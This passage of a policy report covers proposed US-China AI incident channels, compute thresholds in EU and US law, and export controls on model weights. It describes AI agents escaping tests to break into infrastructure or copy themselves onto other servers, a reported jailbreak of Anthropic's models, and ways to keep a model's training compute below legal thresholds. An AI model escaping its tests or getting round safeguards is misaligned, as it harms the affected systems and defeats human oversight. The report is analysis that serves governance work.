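| Purpose | To "exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | To "exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
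| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Terminology | The leaders agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" | No such item |

The difference over dates hardly matters, since both probably refer to the leaders' November meeting in Shenzhen, as The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) suggests. The two sides also disagree over terminology. Trump wrote that Xi "seemed to like" the new name. According to NDTV Profit's *China-US AI Talks*, when reporters asked the Chinese foreign ministry about the name, it replied that it "respects the US side's wording" but did not agree to use it.

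Researchers usually use "superintelligence" only for systems that far exceed people in nearly every field. If officials read "SI incidents" in that sense, the channel would not cover an ordinary AI agent that broke into a bank. This reading is unlikely while the Trump administration uses the term for AI in general. But the White House defines the term only as a name for "the applicable emerging technologies", so negotiators would have to agree on its scope before they could define an incident.

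### How an incident channel would work

The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article by the researcher Christopher LaRoche, which describes the problem that the channel should solve. If AI agents got into sensitive infrastructure in either country, he writes, it is unclear how one government would assure the other that this was not a deliberate attack.

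Suppose an agent being tested by an American company escapes and enters the control system of a Chinese port. Engineers at the port see an intrusion from American IP addresses. Officials in Beijing cannot tell an escaped test agent from a military operation, and may decide to strike back. A working channel would have to take the two governments through four steps.

1. **Deciding that it is an incident.** Stephen Wu, the founder of an investment fund, asked in comments to AFP whether the term would cover a stolen model, an intrusion that used AI, or a market crash. At talks before the September summit, the United States proposed alerts for incidents that count as national security threats, according to Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. The port would qualify. An agent that copied itself onto a university's servers and did no damage might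 not, although it could be an early sign of loss of control. A lower threshold would catch it, at the price of many more alerts. Neither government is likely to report its own spying under any definition, so the channel would mostly cover accidents and the acts of criminals.

2. **Notifying the other side.** The company will probably notice first, and it has to tell its own government quickly. An agreement between two states does not oblige a company to do this unless national law does. A government office then has to reach its counterpart, 12 or 13 hours away by the clock. That calls for a desk with staff on duty day and night, who know whom to wake.

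3. **Disclosing enough to be believed.** The Chinese side would want to know when the agent escaped, which addresses it is using, and whether the company has stopped it. These details would help engineers block the agent, but they could also reveal how the model gets past defences. The American side may therefore prefer to send a short message that the intrusion is an accident and that it is dealing with it. A government behind a real attack would send the same message. The recipient needs something it can check for itself, for instance whether the intrusion ends at the time the sender promised.

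4. **Responding.** The recipient could acknowledge the message and hold off retaliation while the company shuts the agent down. The sender could follow up with a report on the cause, and perhaps an offer to pay for the damage.

Neither government has publicly defined any of these four points. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that it is unclear which incidents would qualify and what each side would have to tell the other. The mechanism was not yet operational in mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), which cites Reuters. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng had discussed it in September, and so far the two sides had relied mainly on direct talks between senior officials. Such talks may be enough for a crisis that unfolds over days,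 but software can spread much faster. The two militaries have separately agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, which doesn't mention AI in that passage.

A 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union is much more precise. Each state promised to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that involved a possible nuclear detonation and could create a risk of nuclear war. The state whose weapon was involved also had to make every effort to render it harmless or destroy it. The agreement therefore specifies which incidents are covered, when to give notice and part of the required response. Negotiators on AI could borrow this structure, although a nuclear detonation is much easier to recognise than an AI incident.

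### Bessent's November account and the Shenzhen understanding

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent described the dialogue as a way to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to share practices for testing models before release and ways of "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology", The Straits Times reports. He did not announce a common test or a test result that would stop a model's release.

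Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. The next day Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC that they had reached an understanding on military AI. In a single interview he described it in three ways, which The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* records:

- Humans should "always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes".
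- SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions".
- "No major military operation should be launched without a human being involved."

These versions would make quite different rules. The first would forbid an air-defence battery that fires at incoming missiles automatically because a person would react too slowly. The other two would probably allow it, since shooting down one missile is not a major operation. A swarm of drones that chooses its own targets after a commander launches it would satisfy the third version, because a person launched it, but the second might still rule it out. According to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth had announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September, so the choice between these versions could matter a great deal to the American military.

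Bessent reported the understanding orally, and no written statement released after the talks included it, according to VOA. News' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026) reports that Trump, Xi and Russian President Vladimir Putin did reaffirm in writing, in a joint declaration issued in Shenzhen, that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". Xi's words to Trump about AI were more general. He said the two countries should prevent security risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*, which cites the state news agency Xinhua.

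The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons was narrower but was written down. Without a text, a later dispute about Shenzhen would depend on what Bessent said on television. Kitsch Liao, a China specialist at the Atlantic Council, supports the understanding but told VOA that decisions reserved for people need clear definitions, because commanders under wartime pressure may otherwise rely on a machine's recommendations. A human who simply approved those recommendations would still be "involved".

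### No limits on models, compute or pace

Neither the September texts nor Bessent's accounts contain a limit on the size of models, on training compute, or on how fast companies develop more capable systems. Earlier in September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had called for slower development at the frontier, which he thought would require the two countries to cooperate. According to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), Trump dismissed existential fears about AI as a "sick conspiracy" to help China, while the Chinese leadership and Chinese-backed media called Amodei's warnings "fearmongering" to help the United States.

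Both suspicions have some basis. A common ceiling on training compute would bind the leader first, which most observers think is the United States. A freeze at present levels would keep China in second place. A rule that looked fair to both would have to avoid both effects, and neither government has publicly proposed one.

The American government refuses limits mainly because it wants to stay ahead. "Whoever wins SI wins," Trump told reporters after Shenzhen. Bessent argued that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models is to keep American laboratories at the frontier, and claimed that any AI-based attack comes from Chinese models. That claim is hard to reconcile with the OpenAI agents that broke into American and Australian government websites. Kratsios also warned that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

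Trump's own position is less settled. He told the APEC summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation", then told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", provided they did not destroy "trillions of dollars of value". He has not said what those regulations would contain.

At the White House, Xi called for "healthy" competition in which each side tries to catch up with the other, and said that continued dialogue could build mutual trust, according to Financial Express' *US-China talks*. He also wants the two countries to guard together against malicious use of AI. Beijing objects to arrangements that exclude it. When the United States and nine partners signed a declaration on securing AI supply chains days before Shenzhen, a Chinese spokeswoman criticised closed groupings. American controls on chip exports add to the grievance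 and make China seem less likely to accept a further limit on compute at Washington's request.

The next occasion for talks is the G20 summit near Miami on 14 and 15 December. Argumenty i Fakty's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026) reports that Trump told Fox News Xi would attend, but Realitatea's *Trump spune că Putin a refuzat invitația* (2026) reports that he told journalists only that China would be represented in some form. The summit's main themes are deregulation, energy security and new technologies, and the United States has asked the G20 not to govern AI. *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'* (Patrick, 2026) describes an agenda that Washington had already stripped of substance by July. The two leaders could make progress on the channel in a private meeting, but a limit on models would be surprising.

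### Whether narrow channels lead to limits or replace them

Supporters of narrow channels argue that rivals have to start somewhere, and LaRoche calls a hotline "a step in the right direction". Cold War history offers limited support for this view. Washington and Moscow agreed on their hotline in June 1963 and signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests less than seven weeks later, but they had been negotiating about tests since 1958, so the treaty owed little to the hotline. A channel also helps only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

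The opposing worry is that a hotline would replace limits. A hotline deals with harm that has already begun, and both governments can cite it when people demand more. Some of those demands go much further. VOA quotes Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, who wants to "pause advanced AI development with urgency". A rule on testing or on the pace of development might have stopped OpenAI's agents from escaping their tests, but a hotline would not have.

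The public record gives no sign that the two governments were close to agreeing on limits and settled for a hotline instead, which weakens this worry. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", and thinks Trump feels free to approve talks because he is confident that the United States is ahead. If he is right, giving up the hotline would not bring a limit any closer, and both governments would have to guess what happened the next time an agent escapes.

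A channel for reporting incidents builds little trust if it is left undefined. Confidence would grow if one government reported an embarrassing accident within hours and the other confirmed the report, but the two sides would first have to agree on what counts as an incident and who receives the report. The exchange on testing may do more to prepare for limits, because a rule for dangerous models needs a test for danger that both sides accept.

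## Limits set by model size and training compute

Nobody can test a model for dangerous abilities before it exists, but its developer knows weeks in advance roughly how large it will be and how much compute its training will take. Several governments have therefore set legal thresholds for training compute in place of a direct test for danger. Developers whose models cross a threshold must notify a regulator, run evaluations or publish safety plans. A "limit" in this section means the threshold at which such duties begin, since none of the laws below forbids a model for being too large.

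### From parameters to training compute

EU legislators started with the number of parameters, the obvious measure of a model's size. In a recital (an explanatory passage) of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, they suggested that a model with at least a billion parameters and a large amount of training data should count as general-purpose. The European Commission later needed a criterion that companies could check, and it chose training compute. According to its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), compute combines the number of parameters and the amount of training data in a single figure, which developers can estimate fairly easily.

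A model with fewer parameters can take more compute to train, as two anonymous models in the guidelines' annex show. One has 3.8 billion parameters and was trained on 3.3 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), which took about 7.5 × 10²² FLOP. The other has 600 million parameters but was trained on 36 trillion tokens, which took 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, nearly twice as much. The smaller model falls short of the recital's one billion parameters, but it is the only one of the two that exceeds the threshold of 10²³ FLOP that the Commission adopted instead.

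The two measures still agree for a typical small model. A model with exactly a billion parameters reaches 10²³ FLOP after training on about 17 trillion tokens, which is a lot of text but not unusual today.

### Estimating training compute

For most language models, a short formula gives a good estimate:

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

*C* is the training compute in FLOP, *N* is the number of parameters the model uses for each token, and *D* is the number of training tokens.

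The 6 comes from counting the arithmetic for one token. To make a prediction, the model multiplies each parameter in use by some other number and adds the result to a running total. That is one multiplication and one addition, so 2 operations per parameter. Engineers call this the forward pass. The training program then has to find the slope of the error for every parameter, as in the taxi-fare example, and it does so by working backwards through the model. This backward pass takes about 4 operations per parameter: 2 to find how the error depends on that parameter, and 2 to pass the error back to the previous layer. The total is 6. (Changing the parameters takes some arithmetic too, but the program does that only once for a large batch of tokens, so the estimate can ignore it.)

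A dense model uses every parameter to process every token. A mixture-of-experts model contains many smaller networks, called experts, and selects only a few of them to process each token, so *N* is much smaller than the total number of parameters. The table compares a dense model with an illustrative mixture-of-experts model.

| | Dense model | Mixture-of-experts model |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 405 billion | About 1 trillion |
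| Parameters used per token (*N*) | 405 billion | 49 billion |
| Training tokens (*D*) | 15.6 trillion | 20 trillion (assumed) |
| Training compute (6*ND*) | 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 5.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Position relative to 10²⁵ | Above | Below |

The larger model has more than twice as many parameters as the smaller one but took less than a sixth of the computation to train, so it falls below the threshold of 10²⁵ operations, which the smaller model exceeds. The larger model would have to train on about 34 trillion tokens to reach that threshold.

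The dense model is Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024. *Training Compute Thresholds*, a 2025 study by Erben, Negele and colleagues for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, compared the simple formula with a detailed calculation that includes the extra computation long texts require. The detailed figure was 4.06 × 10²⁵, about 6% higher. The simple formula is therefore accurate enough for the Commission, which accepts estimates with an error of up to 30%.

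Using the wrong *N* causes a far larger error. If an official put all trillion parameters of the second model into the formula, the result would be 1.2 × 10²⁶, twenty times too high and above every threshold in current law. The Commission's formula uses the total number of parameters, but the guidelines restrict it to dense models. For other models, Erben and colleagues recommend counting only the parameters in use.

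### Thresholds in law

The EU uses two thresholds for training compute. Above 10²³ FLOP, the Commission normally treats a model as general-purpose if it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. A model that can only transcribe speech or play chess is not treated as general-purpose, however much compute was used to train it. Above 10²⁵ FLOP, the EU AI Act presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and therefore classes it as a model with systemic risk.

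A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has crossed or will cross the higher threshold. Because providers reserve their chips in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate training compute before the main training run begins. They must also evaluate the model, reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a provider that fails to meet these obligations up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and it can have a model withdrawn from the market.

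A provider can challenge the presumption by submitting benchmark results to show that its model is not among the most advanced, and the Commission does not treat "most advanced" as a fixed level. Models that were on the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Llama 3.1 405B will be three years old by then, and Meta could fairly argue that it is far from the most advanced. The Commission does not accept safeguards as grounds for an exemption, so Meta could not argue that its safeguards have removed the risk. The duties continue to apply while the Commission considers a challenge.

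The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as posing a systemic risk. Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models with Systemic Risk* reproduces the criteria from Annex XIII of the Act, which lists the number of parameters first, ahead of training data and training compute. Other criteria include test results, the number of users and the tools a model can use. The trillion-parameter model could therefore still face the stricter duties. Parameter count remains useful evidence in these individual decisions, although it no longer works well as an automatic trigger.

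In the United States, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required companies to report to the federal government when they trained or planned to train a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. The threshold was 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, presumably because a small specialised model could help someone design a pathogen. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), an earlier paper with the same title as Erben and colleagues' study, notes that no model had officially reached the general threshold by July 2024. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A separate rule on exporting model weights, issued the same month, also used a threshold of 10²⁶.

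Two state laws still use a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. California's SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more compute than that threshold, including later fine-tuning, and imposes its heavier duties only on companies with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, after amendments that brought it close to California's law, uses the same compute and revenue thresholds.

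| Rule | Threshold | Main effect | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission guidelines | 10²³ FLOP | Model normally counts as general-purpose; documentation, copyright policy, summary of training data | In use; guidance only |
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | 10²⁵ FLOP | Presumption of systemic risk; notification, evaluation, risk reduction, security | In force; fines possible |
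| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ operations; 10²³ for biological sequence data | Reports to the federal government | Revoked in January 2025 |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | Published safety information and incident reports; published safety framework for large companies | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ operations | Published safety framework; incident reports within 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

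China does not appear to have a comparable compute threshold in force. Its 2023 interim measures on generative AI require a security assessment for public services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, regardless of model size. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, lists a draft Chinese AI law among the rules that tie scrutiny to compute, but the drafts then in circulation came from scholars, not the government, and had no legal force. A Chinese company whose model crosses 10²⁵ FLOP has duties under the AI Act if it offers the model in Europe, but crossing that threshold does not change its duties in China.

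### What a compute figure misses

Training compute is a useful proxy for danger only as long as it tracks what a model can do. Language models have become better at predicting text as developers used more compute to train them, but developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) cites methods that train only part of a network at a time, and warns that a FLOP ceiling may not correlate with the spread of risky models. If better methods halved the compute needed each year, an ability that took 10²⁵ FLOP in 2024 would take 2.5 × 10²⁴ in 2026, and a developer could reach it without crossing a reporting threshold set at 10²⁵.

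Erben and colleagues answer that companies have usually spent such savings on more capable models instead of cutting their computing bills. If so, the strongest new models will stay above the threshold. This helps a regulator who wants to see new dangers first, but it doesn't help much with models that reach the same abilities a year or two later using less compute.

Distillation speeds up that second wave. A developer trains a small "student" model on text written by a large "teacher" model, and the student picks up much of the teacher's skill. Under the Commission's guidelines, the student's developer must count the computation used to generate the text, unless the text is public, but not the computation used to train the teacher. For example, a dense teacher with 400 billion parameters uses 8 × 10²³ FLOP to write a trillion tokens, because writing needs only forward passes, at 2 operations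 per parameter for each token. Training a student with 30 billion parameters on those tokens and nine trillion others adds 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The total is 2.6 × 10²⁴, about a quarter of the EU's higher threshold, although the teacher may have been far above it.

Legislators can write rules that cover distilled models. The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025, before later amendments, also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the compute for their own training cost more than $5 million. To enforce such a rule, the regulator has to know which model was distilled, and a company that has copied a rival's model without permission is unlikely to report it.

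Reinforcement learning causes a different problem, because a developer whose model started below the 10²⁵-operation threshold might have to notify the Commission months later, when the model has been on sale for some time. In this kind of training, the model attempts a large number of tasks, a program scores the attempts, and the successful kinds of answer become more likely. The Commission's general rule is to count all computation that contributes to a model's abilities, which should include reinforcement learning. If the model trains on everything it writes, each token takes about 8 operations per parameter in use: 2 to write it and 6 to learn from it. At that rate, the trillion-parameter model would cross the threshold after roughly 10.5 trillion tokens of reinforcement learning.

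Counting compute works, but a modest amount of well-chosen training can improve a model's skills in one area much more than the same amount of general training. Erben and colleagues concede that compute thresholds would stop working entirely if companies no longer enlarged their base models and improved them only through this kind of low-compute training. In 2025 they saw no sign of this, because spending on training was still rising fast.

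The worry is more pressing when a company modifies another developer's model. According to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, the company normally becomes responsible for the model under the EU AI Act only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third is almost 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A company could use a tenth of that to teach the model to find security flaws in software without taking on a provider's obligations to the Commission.

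Training thresholds don't count the computation a model uses after release. Many current models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and they solve harder problems when users let them write more. If the trillion-parameter model writes a million tokens about one problem, it uses about 10¹⁷ FLOP, roughly a sixty-millionth of its training compute. That could be enough for it to succeed at a difficult task it would otherwise fail. Adding this computation to the training total wouldn't help much, because it is so small and depends on the customer. Evaluators can account for it better by giving a model plenty of time and tools during tests.

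Outsiders usually cannot check whether a model exceeds a compute threshold. *Data-Centric AI Governance* pointed out in 2024 that most developers of well-known commercial models do not publish their training compute, and its own figures for GPT-4 (2.2 × 10²⁵) and Gemini 1.5 (5 × 10²⁵) are third-party estimates. Companies are no more open about the leading closed models of 2026, so any public list of models above 10²⁶ is partly guesswork. Regulators can demand the figure, but even an honest figure has a margin of error. A developer who reports 9 × 10²⁴ with the permitted 30% error may have used up to 1.17 × 10²⁵.

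### Thresholds as a first filter

Supporters of compute thresholds accept most of these objections and defend a limited use. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests using compute as an initial metric to identify models that need further evaluation, though it mistakenly gives the unit as operations per second. *Training Compute Thresholds* similarly argues that crossing a threshold should lead to more scrutiny, which should then determine what happens next.

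*The Governance Misspecification Problem*, a legal article on rules that rely on imperfect measures, takes a comparison with speed limits from the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer. A limit of 55 miles per hour catches some safe drivers and misses some dangerous ones, but drivers and police can apply it much more easily than an instruction to drive safely. A developer can likewise apply a compute threshold with a short calculation.

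The strength of this argument depends on what the rule requires of models above the threshold. If the developer only has to send a notification and run some tests, mistakenly including a harmless model costs little compared with training it. A ban would destroy a useful product, and the case for such a crude measure would be much weaker. The EU and the American states have taken the safer course of imposing requirements like notification and testing rather than bans.

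Regulators also need another way to identify dangerous models that a size or compute threshold misses. The Commission's power to classify models individually is meant for this, but officials can use it only if they know that a model exists and have some evidence of what it can do. They can download and test an open-weight model, but for an unreleased model that a company keeps on its own servers, they would depend on the company or a whistleblower for information.

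### How many models cross each line

A training compute threshold that at first covers only a few models can soon cover dozens. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, report that by April 2025 about 30 publicly available models had been trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and two with more than 10²⁶. Their forecasts, shown in the table, are based on projections of how much compute AI companies would have, what share they would spend on training, and how they would divide that share among models of different sizes.

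| Measure | Median forecast | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028 | 165 | 103–306 |
| Models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the end of 2028 | 81 | 45–148 |
| New models per year within a factor of ten of the largest | 14–16 | 6–35 |

These figures do not directly give the number of regulated models, because some models will never reach the European market, others may not count as general-purpose, and the data leave out many lesser-known ones. Erben and colleagues also forecast the number of models above 10²⁵ for three dates between August 2025 and August 2026, with results ranging from 25 to 2,007. That range is nearly useless for deciding how many evaluators to hire, and it shows how uncertain the effect of the EU's threshold was just as its duties began to apply.

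Erben and colleagues recommend raising the threshold to 10²⁶, because 10²⁵ now covers older models that probably pose no systemic risk. They want regulators to focus on the 10 to 20 most advanced models and to review the threshold twice a year. The Commission can legally change it without new legislation, but the July 2026 consolidated text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51* still has 10²⁵. Raising the threshold seems right given the Act's definition, which compares a model with the most advanced ones of its time. But Kumar and Manning forecast that a threshold of 10²⁶ would cover about 80 models by the end of 2028, so one increase would not be enough.

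If the aim is to catch every model with a particular dangerous ability, the compute threshold has to fall as training methods improve, and it will then cover more and more models. A threshold meant to track new frontier models has to rise, so no single number can serve both purposes. A workable combination would be a rising compute threshold for new frontier models and a capability test for the cheaper models that follow, although someone would have to pay for a large number of tests.

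A threshold that adjusts automatically, for instance one set at a tenth of the largest training run so far, would keep the number of models it covers steadier, as the table's last row suggests. But it would also depend on a figure that the leading company may want to keep secret. Erben and colleagues warn that a company could influence the threshold by choosing what to disclose, and that developers might find it harder to plan.

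### Why no agreement between governments sets a number

No intergovernmental agreement in force contains a training-compute threshold. The closest equivalent is the EU's threshold, which applies in 27 countries and to foreign companies that offer their models there. But the EU has institutions that can amend the threshold, demand evidence and impose fines. The forums described earlier have none of these powers, and researchers' draft treaties that include thresholds would have to create them.

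These limits are particularly hard to keep up to date. Erben and colleagues estimate that training compute for notable models grew four- to five-fold a year between 2018 and 2024. If this growth continued and governments needed three years to renegotiate a limit, the compute used to train the largest models would increase by a factor of 64 to 125 in the meantime.

Gaps in treaty wording have also been a problem in arms control. In the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to place nuclear weapons "in orbit". As *The Governance Misspecification Problem* recounts, the Soviet Union then developed a missile that entered an orbital path but came down before completing a full circle, so it arguably was never in orbit. The two countries did not agree to close this gap until 1979, in the SALT II treaty, which never entered into force. Distillation could create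 a similar gap in a compute treaty, because a state could keep every new training run below the limit by using teacher models it had trained before the treaty began.

Governments also disagree about what should happen when a model exceeds a compute threshold. Biden's order and California's law both set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, but the order made companies report to the federal government, while the state law mostly makes them inform the public. The EU sets a lower threshold and requires evaluations above it. A shared threshold would therefore mean little until governments agreed on the duty attached to it. The main obstacle to such an agreement is that the United States and China each fear holding back their own companies.

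In 2024 Belfield thought that 10²⁶ operations had emerged as a standard threshold for extra scrutiny. He proposed that an international agency could harmonise and monitor national rules, and that countries taking part would get access to advanced chips. The plan depended on a US federal rule, which Trump revoked four months after the proposal. California and New York cannot fill the gap, because the US Constitution bars states from making treaties.

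A more modest agreement might set a common method for counting training compute. The Commission's guidelines exclude the compute used to generate public synthetic data, while California's definition does not mention synthetic data. Suppose a developer spends 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP on training and another 2 × 10²⁵ on generating text that it publishes and then trains on. The total is 9 × 10²⁵ under the EU's method, but if California counted the generated text, the total would be 1.1 × 10²⁶, which is above the state's threshold. Governments could agree on a counting method without accepting any limit, and they would need one for a shared threshold to mean the same thing in two countries.

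## Controls on the transfer and release of model weights

Thresholds for size and compute apply while a developer is planning or training a model. Once training ends, the model is a file, and governments have to decide who may use it. Someone abroad might receive the file from the developer, steal it, download it after the developer publishes it, or use the model over the internet without having the file. A control that stops one of these may not stop the others.

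### Export, remote access, theft and publication

An export control requires a company to get a government licence before it sends weights abroad, whether on a drive or over a network. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues these licences. Large companies mostly comply, because they keep records and have a lot to lose. But customs officers never see the file, so BIS depends on those records. A licence also can't guarantee what happens to the weights after delivery. In its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), BIS accepted that theft or diversion is possible even when the recipient is a vetted company in an allied country.

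A control on remote access covers customers who send questions to a model on the developer's servers. The developer has to enforce it, and can do so quickly by closing an account. Identifying the customer is difficult, because an account doesn't reliably show a person's nationality and many people use a model indirectly. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warns businesses that a sales program, for example, may pass on requests from staff in a dozen countries.

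Licensing rules don't stop theft, so protection against it depends on the developer's security. The EU requires such security for the largest models, and the companies that signed the Seoul commitments promised it. One useful measure is to cap how fast the machines that hold the weights can send data out. A 200-gigabyte file takes about 27 minutes to transfer at a gigabit per second, but more than two days at a megabyte per second, which gives the security team a chance to notice. The cap helps less against an employee with direct access to the machines. Even if police later arrest the thief, they can't be sure of finding every copy.

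Publication is the hardest to control because a published file cannot be recalled. A court can order a website to take the weights down, but people who already have them can post them elsewhere. In early 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had put them on a public forum. If an open model has a dangerous flaw, its developer can publish a better version, but anyone who prefers the flawed one can keep it, whereas the developer of a closed model can fix it for every customer at once. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. For the weights themselves, the last such point is just before they are uploaded.

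### The American rule of January 2025

BIS published its framework in the last week of the Biden administration. It widened controls on chips and introduced the first American export control specifically on model weights. According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, the control covered any closed model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A company would need a licence to send such weights to anyone in any country. *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI*, by the law firm Wiley, lists 18 foreign destinations for which officials would presume approval, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan. Elsewhere they would presume refusal, unless an exception applied. Only ten EU members were on the list, so a licence to send weights to a data centre in Poland, for example, would have been hard to get.

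The rule also covered some weights produced abroad. Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* describes a "foreign direct product" provision for weights, a type of provision the United States uses to claim authority over goods that foreigners make with American technology. BIS also told American cloud companies to be careful when the US subsidiary of a foreign group trained an advanced model on their servers and then asked for the weights.

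Open-weight models were exempt, so a developer would have needed a licence to send its weights to one firm in Warsaw but not to publish them worldwide. American export regulations generally exclude published software, so BIS would have had to change more than one rule to close this gap.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* recounts that on 13 May the Trump administration announced it was rescinding the rule, which it said had "stifled American innovation". Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) refers to a policy of not enforcing the rule, so BIS may not have completed the formal repeal. Either way, no company had to obtain a licence for weights under the rule.

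### The suspension of Mythos 5 and Fable 5

The next American control came in a private letter that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic on 12 June 2026. He ordered the company to get a licence before giving foreign nationals anywhere in the world access to its two most capable models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The two share an underlying model. Fable was available to the public with extra safeguards, particularly against its use for hacking, while selected organisations could use Mythos with some of those safeguards removed. The order covered foreign nationals living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. The company couldn't separate its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone.

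The government was apparently worried about a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests so that a model ignores its safeguards. Gold (2026) writes in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* that CNN learned Amazon had reported one. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes the technique as asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The company said that the vulnerabilities were minor and that other public models could find the same ones. It had a commercial interest in saying so, but the government's letter gave no reasons that outsiders could weigh against Anthropic's account. S&P Global (2026) reports that BIS head Jeffrey Kessler later told a House committee the letter was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks.

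Anthropic's statement confirms that it received an export control directive citing national security authorities. The letter itself, which Bloomberg published on 16 June, names two legal grounds:

- **Section 744.22 of the Export Administration Regulations.** BIS may inform a company that it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will end up with military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.
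- **Section 4817(b)(1) of Title 50 of the US Code**, part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security.

Neither fits the order well. The first concerns a short list of countries, while the order applied to every foreign national. The second belongs to a section of the law that also requires consultation between departments and public notice. In *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), from Rep. Liccardo's office, two Democratic and two Republican House members asked whether Commerce had followed that process. Kessler answered at the July hearing that a letter of this kind needs no review by other departments.

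A more basic question is whether a customer who sends a question and gets an answer has received an export at all. Under the regulations, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. But a Fable user sees only the answers and never the weights, so Harvard Law Review calls it a stretch to treat this as a release. Mayer Brown adds that BIS issued three opinions between 2009 and 2014 that treated remote use of software as outside export control. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that BIS does not already have it.

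An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June. Three days later, Lutnick allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and users began to regain access the next day (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*). Lutnick wrote in a letter that Anthropic had "agreed to proactively detect and address security risks" (Engadget, 2026, *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models*, quoting the Financial Times). The quoted wording does not mention a test that the models had to pass.

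No customer could use Mythos 5 for two weeks, or Fable 5 for 18 days. The control worked this well only because the files had stayed on servers that Anthropic controlled. The government may use the control again, and that threat means its voluntary programme of testing before release is not entirely voluntary. Kessler said companies now know that BIS has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't take part.

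### China's draft of October 2026

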